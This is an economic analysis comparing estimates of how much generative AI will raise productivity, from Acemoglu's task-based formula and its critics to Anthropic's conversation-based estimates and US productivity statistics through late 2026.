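A business using a language model may still have to pay to connect it to its own records, test it and correct its mistakes. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the original computer vision team argue that these costs make their study a reasonable guide to language models. Their argument is sound for complex uses, such as handling insurance claims from start to finish, but much weaker for drafting emails or summarising documents, which people can do with an ordinary chatbot. The profitable share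 for generative AI is therefore probably well above the 23% estimated for computer vision, but nobody has estimated it nearly as carefully.

Aghion and Bunel chose 50% because computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year. They read from a chart by Svanberg and colleagues that automation would be profitable for about half of visual work after ten years if costs fell that fast, and for about 80% if costs halved every year. But computing is only one part of the cost of a system, and Svanberg and colleagues had already assumed that it would get 22% cheaper each year. They found that firms building their own systems could profitably automate only 49% of visual work, even if data and computing were free and the systems needed very little engineering. Neil Thompson, one of the team, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell 20% a year, automating visual tasks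 would take decades to become economical for firms. 50% is still a sensible guess for generative AI, but the reason is that businesses can share models, not that computing is getting cheaper.

Joseph Briggs made a broader case for optimism in Goldman Sachs' June 2024 report on AI spending, which also contains an interview with Acemoglu. Briggs agreed that many exposed tasks were not worth automating at the time and might not be within ten years. But he argued that the possible savings were large and that new technologies usually get cheaper, so businesses would eventually automate many more of these tasks. He also objected that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out what displaced workers produce in their new jobs and the value of new tasks. Briggs expected AI to raise US productivity by about 9% over a decade.

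In the interview, Acemoglu replied to this kind of argument by questioning whether more data and computing power would bring matching improvements in what AI can do for a business. He also said the arrival of new tasks and products was "not a law of nature".

Briggs is probably right about costs, but cheaper AI can't explain most of his disagreement with Acemoglu. If every exposed task were profitable to do with AI and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's TFP gain would be 2.9%. The rest of Briggs's 9% would have to come from AI affecting more tasks, saving more on each, or creating new jobs and tasks, which the formula leaves out.

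### How much AI saves on each task

The formula works properly only with the fall in cost, but researchers report the benefits of AI in different ways. If a worker produces 14% more per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by 1 − 1/1.14, or 12%. If a worker takes 40% less time, the labour cost falls by 40% and output per hour rises by 67%.

Acemoglu's 27% averages a rise in output per hour, from the customer-service study, with a fall in time, from the writing study. Converting both to cost savings lowers the average only slightly, to 26%, and gives a TFP gain of 0.64%. When the effects are larger, mixing the two measures can change the estimate greatly.

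Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks that took an average of 26 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 language models. Participants with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, mainly because they worked faster, since the base pay for each acceptable task was fixed. Among those with AI, participants worked about 8% faster for each year newer their model was.

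Merali then projected five more years of such progress to represent the average for the coming decade. By then, workers with AI would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive as workers without it, a gain of 175%. Merali put this gain into Acemoglu's formula and left out the profitable share, on the grounds that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20%

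The 175% enters the formula as a cost saving, but no cost can fall by more than 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 1/2.75 of the time, so the saving is 64%. With that correction the formula gives 7.2%, and an exact calculation with an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 8.5%. If AI is worth using in 23% of exposed tasks, the gain falls to 1.7%. Most of the difference between Merali's 20% and Acemoglu's 0.66% therefore comes from the mistaken conversion and from omitting the share of exposed tasks where AI is worth using, not from the experiment.

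The experiment does suggest that 27% is too low for professional work. An 81% gain in speed is a saving of 45%, which would raise Acemoglu's result to 1.1% if nothing else changed. The gains were far smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Merali couldn't rule out that AI had no effect on those tasks. But participants had only a basic chatbot, so this result is weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, which can operate software themselves.

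Another of Merali's findings suggests that future savings could be larger. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, while people using AI scored about 4.3 however good their model was. Participants seem to have made the best models' work worse. A business that let AI do such a task alone might save nearly all the labour cost, with someone needed only to check the result. But larger savings alone would not produce a huge gain, because TFP would rise by only 2.4% even if AI did all of Acemoglu's profitable tasks for nothing.

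These experiments probably overstate AI's benefits in other ways. Researchers choose tasks they expect AI to help with, and they usually measure the worker's time without subtracting what the employer pays for the software. Savings may also be smaller in the tasks economists add when they broaden the definition of exposure. Aghion and Bunel apply their 40% saving equally to all the exposed tasks for which businesses find AI profitable, including those it can only partly do.

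### Other estimates

Arnon changes fewer of Acemoglu's inputs than Aghion and Bunel do. He doubles the exposed share to 40% but starts with the same 23% profitable share, and assumes labour savings will grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. He also allows for the time businesses take to adopt AI, based on how earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing spread. On these assumptions, AI raises TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Its contribution to annual TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades as businesses run out of tasks to hand over to AI.

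Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula for their scenarios, which cover the six years to 2030. They replace the profitable share with the share of affected work that people or firms actually do with AI. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work in them, and it cuts the cost of that work by 36%. This raises TFP by about 3%. The gain in the modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast but arrives in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, and TFP rises by 13.4%. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the extreme one shows what someone would have to believe about AI to expect such growth, and isn't evidence that it will happen.

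In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the OECD's Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief went beyond the simple multiplication by modelling industries separately, including what each buys from the others. In their model, cheaper legal or software services can lower costs in other industries, but industries that gain little from AI can hold back the total. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The higher figures assume that businesses adopt AI faster and that it becomes able to help with more tasks. The TFP gains add up to between 2.5% and 6.2% over the decade, about four to nine times Acemoglu's estimate.

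The table compares the inputs of the studies that use some version of Acemoglu's formula. Korinek and colleagues state their savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Profitable or used share | Labour cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Acemoglu, with hard-to-learn tasks | 20% | 23% | 22% | 0.53% in 10 years |
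| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Merali, as published | 20% | left out | 175% (a productivity gain) | 20% in 10 years |
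| Merali, corrected, with 23% profitable | 20% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% in 10 years |

The most defensible inputs lie between Acemoglu's and those of Aghion and Bunel. If 40% of work is exposed to AI, AI pays for itself in 50% of that work, and the labour saving is between 27% and 45%, the formula gives a TFP gain of 2.9% to 4.8% over ten years. That is roughly four to seven times Acemoglu's estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumption that AI pays for itself in 50% of exposed work, for which there is still no direct evidence.

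## History, usage records and statistics: what has been observed

Economists can estimate AI's effect on productivity from the gains earlier technologies brought, or from what businesses already gain from software, without guessing how many tasks AI will take over. Both methods give results several times Acemoglu's, but each depends on an assumption about how closely AI resembles earlier technology.

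### Electricity, computers and software

In addition to making a task-based estimate, Aghion and Bunel compared AI with two earlier waves of technology. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, after factories had electrified. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as businesses adopted computers and the internet. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade if it matched the first wave, or 0.8 if it matched the second.

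Aghion and Bunel base their timing for AI's productivity gains on electricity. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, so owners had to arrange the machines along it. Owners couldn't arrange them in the order of the work until the 1910s, when each machine got its own small motor. This led to the assembly line, and the gains came about thirty years after the invention. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the spread of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains are due about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, long after Acemoglu's forecast ends.

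The comparison also attributes each acceleration entirely to the technology, although Europe in the 1920s was still recovering from World War I, and it uses only two technologies, both of which succeeded. Aghion and Bunel don't expect the boost to last, because growth falls back once every business has adopted the technology. After 2007, US productivity growth dropped to 1.0% a year.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, base their forecast on investment. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces software, research, designs and other knowledge, and a downstream sector, which uses this knowledge to make everything else. AI can make the upstream sector more productive and give the downstream sector more and better software. The size of both effects depends on how large the upstream sector already is. Steam engines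 improved quickly, but their production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP. Software is already at about 4% in some economies, and the upstream sector as a whole is at 10% to 15%. The researchers therefore expect AI to raise productivity sooner than steam did, adding as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, where companies have invested less in software and gained less from it.

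They also argue that AI is already visible in the statistics. US labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and they attribute half of the increase to software. They choose 2017 because Google researchers published the design behind modern language models that year, but ChatGPT arrived only at the end of 2022, so much of the gain probably came from ordinary software. Their results are good evidence that software can add a full point a year to US productivity growth. To forecast another point from AI, they have to assume that AI will keep improving faster than the average technology.

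### Time saved in conversations with Claude

AI companies have records of how people use their products. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic researchers had the company's model, Claude, read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. In the most extreme example, users developed a school curriculum in 11 minutes instead of an estimated 4.5 hours.

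The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, weighted each task by its share of US pay, and counted no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample. They assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would not improve. On these assumptions, AI adds 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth, about 17 times Acemoglu's figures.

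Anthropic and Acemoglu both used Hulten's theorem, so their estimates differ because of the inputs and how each measured the savings. With an average saving of 80%, Anthropic's result implies that AI affects about 11% of the economy's work. That is a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6% but less than the 20% of work he considers exposed. Most of the gap comes from the saving on each task. Anthropic measures it as a logarithm, which turns an 80% saving into a gain of 161%. This is the same as compounding with a fixed share, so it overstates large savings. Multiplying 11% by 80%, as Acemoglu would, gives about 0.9 points a year.

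In January 2026, Anthropic published a revision based on a million conversations. It made two corrections:

- Claude doesn't always succeed, and its success rate on the chat service ranged from about 70% on simple tasks to 66% on college-level ones. Reducing the savings accordingly lowers the 1.8 points to 1.2, or to 1.0 in data from businesses that build Claude into their own software.
- Tasks within a job, such as planning lessons and teaching them, are often complements. With an elasticity of 0.5, and after allowing for failures, the gain falls to 0.8 points for the chat service and 0.6 for business software.

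A footnote in the same report shows that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced their earlier figure of 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year.

The other weaknesses mostly suggest a smaller gain. Claude estimates the time saved, and the company could check its estimates only on software tasks. For 1,000 of these, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the time developers actually took, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That check covered only the time people need without AI. The calculation also applies the savings to every instance of a task in the economy, although users bring Claude the tasks they think it will do well. Claude's estimates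 can't account for work done after a conversation ends, such as the hour a lawyer may spend checking the citations in a brief.

Anthropic assumes that AI's abilities will stay at their late-2025 level for a decade, an error that biases the estimate downward. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude was increasingly doing long tasks on its own and that chat transcripts no longer fully showed how people used it.

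The table gives these estimates as ten-year gains in output per worker or per hour, the scale used for the earlier forecasts.

| Estimate | Annual gain in points | Ten-year gain | Multiple of Acemoglu's 1.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel, computers | 0.8 | 8% | 7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, electricity | 1.3 | 14% | 12 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, US | up to 1.0 | up to 10% | up to 9 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, Europe | 0.3 | 3% | 2.6 |
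| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 20% | 17 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, both corrections | 0.6–0.8 | 6–8% | 5–7 |

### What happened to pay and hours in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied whether AI had changed workers' pay or hours in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official job records. Imas summarises the latest version in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In firms that provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

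This result can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from a moderately higher one, because two years of his predicted gains would amount to only about 0.2% across the economy. It is less consistent with Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 points a year, which would come to more than 3.6% in two years if the gains arrived evenly and workers received them as pay. Neither condition necessarily holds. An employee who finishes a report early may take a longer break or start another report. Starting another raises output but not recorded hours, and the employer may keep the proceeds. About 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's work, so some of the saved time went into using the technology.

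According to Imas, a 2024 survey of American workers by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming implied that generative AI was already saving 1.4% of all US working time, more than the saving of about 1.2% that Acemoglu's inputs imply after ten years. But people are poor judges of the time AI saves them. When the evaluation group METR timed 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, they took 19% longer when using AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The experiment was small and the tools are now old, but it is a good reason not to take the survey figure literally.

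### Did US productivity take off in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-service study, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect was now visible in national statistics. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP appeared to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, so fewer workers than expected seemed to be producing just as much.

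Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "productivity J-curve". When a business adopts a major technology, its staff spend months reorganising and learning, and national accounts record their hours but not the value of what they have built. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises. The idea is plausible, and Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson found that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would raise the level of US TFP by 15.9%. But the J-curve is hard to test on a few years of data, because weak growth can count as the dip and strong growth as the recovery.

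Later figures weakened Brynjolfsson's case that productivity took off in 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported a revised official estimate of 2.1% productivity growth for 2025 as a whole, and business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. Productivity had grown by 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, so growth slowed in 2025. Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7% is closer to the increase between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, which was 2.5% according to the revised release.

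His argument nonetheless persuaded two economists who had doubted that AI was visible in the national data. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, noted in March 2026 that productivity had grown an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, the best record of any business cycle since 1973 except the dot-com era. The same month, Imas added a note to his review saying that the newest data showed signs of AI's effect. He had previously written that the gains found in experiments had not reached the national figures. He said they might be slow to do so because researchers study narrow tasks and train the participants, while ordinary workers often get no training, and because a programmer who writes code twice as fast still waits for colleagues to review it.

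Faster growth since 2019 is poor evidence of AI's effect, because about half of that period came before ChatGPT. Business survey results conflict on AI's effect since then. Imas cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Another, by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, found that AI had raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs in that survey expected the gains to double in 2026. If they are right, the US economy could pass the total gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years in about two. However, they also believed AI had helped much more than their firms' revenue indicated.

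### The official figures to late 2026

US productivity growth has not risen further since Brynjolfsson's article. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the release did not explain the changes.

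Productivity growth in a single quarter is a bad guide because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its estimates heavily. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau had cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 by more than half. The bureau first estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It later raised that estimate to 2.1%, according to a market commentary carried by 24/7 Wall St.

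| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | – |

British statisticians have also had trouble measuring productivity. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that UK output per hour rose by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter, based on a new method of counting hours. The old survey recorded more hours worked, so it showed slower productivity growth from the same output.

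### How large an effect would have to be to show

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or about 0.12 to labour productivity growth. No one could detect an effect that small in productivity statistics. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average labour productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because it had revised down hours worked. That revision was larger than the annual effect Acemoglu predicts.

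A rough calculation shows how long economists would have to wait. Suppose productivity growth typically strays from its trend by one percentage point in a given year. Averaging over *n* years reduces this noise to 1/√*n*, and an effect stands out clearly when it is about twice the noise:

*n* = (2 / annual effect)²

An effect of 1.5 percentage points would be detectable after about two years, and one of 0.8 points after about six. An effect of 0.12 points would take nearly 300 years to detect. Detection would actually take longer in each case, because nobody knows exactly what the trend would have been without AI.

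Economists can therefore use the statistics to refute a large forecast, but not to confirm Acemoglu's. With growth at 2.1%, AI could already be adding 1.5 points only if growth without it had fallen to 0.6%, less than half the average of the decade before 2025. But Hatzius and colleagues forecast a boost that begins only after AI has spread widely, so its absence in 2026 wouldn't refute them. Even if growth visibly accelerated, the cause would still be uncertain. The gap between 1.4% and 2.2% is as large as the boost from the computer wave in Aghion and Bunel's comparison, and economists still disagree about how much of that gap comes from AI.

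### Acemoglu's premises two years on

Adoption and ability are easier to observe than productivity, and both have changed in ways that count against Acemoglu's 2024 paper. The paper noted that fewer than 1.5% of US firms had invested in AI in 2019. By late 2026, about a quarter of US businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms were using it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Comparing the 2019 and 2026 figures exaggerates the increase, because using AI may require only a subscription and so takes less commitment than investing in it. Neither figure measures how much of their work firms do with AI. If a quarter of firms used it for a twentieth of their work, it would still affect far less than the 4.6% of all work that Acemoglu expects it to affect by 2034.

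The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This is further evidence that two of Acemoglu's inputs are too low. His exposed share comes from ratings made in 2023, when no language model could have completed many such projects, and his 7% saving is for hard-to-learn tasks, which freelance work often involves. But the index doesn't show how much a business would save. The agent still fails on most projects, and someone has to identify the failures. Freelance projects also come with written instructions and a clear end, unlike much of the work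 inside a company. Official figures can't yet show the new model's effect on productivity, because the latest ones end in September.

### Where Acemoglu stood in 2026

Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that AI would raise TFP by about 0.55% over the next decade, that businesses would profitably automate about 5% of tasks, and that GDP would rise by 1% to 1.5%. In 2024 he estimated a TFP gain of 0.53% after allowing for hard-to-learn tasks, and his original figure for the share of tasks automated was 4.6%.

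Acemoglu defended the low figure by arguing that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are a small part of the economy. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, and it applies to Anthropic's conversations too. He also said that current models still do badly at work that requires reading a situation or connecting ideas from different fields. But the technology was changing quickly, and Anthropic reported the 41.3% figure five months after the interview.

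His doubts about adoption have held up better. Acemoglu discussed AI agents, apps and technology companies' hiring of economists in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that May (O'Donnell 2026, *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims*). Digital Today reported that he contrasted AI apps with PowerPoint and Word, which anyone could install and use straight away. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative quotes him calling it "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people. He wants companies to design them to extend what workers can do. If AI remains hard to fit into ordinary jobs, businesses may leave much of its ability unused for years.

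He also worried that companies with a stake in the results would dominate research on AI and work. Digital Today counted ten economists at Anthropic and reported that Google DeepMind had just hired Imas. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Imas changed his mind about the productivity data two months before the Digital Today report, and Anthropic's own economists published the corrections that cut their estimate by more than half.
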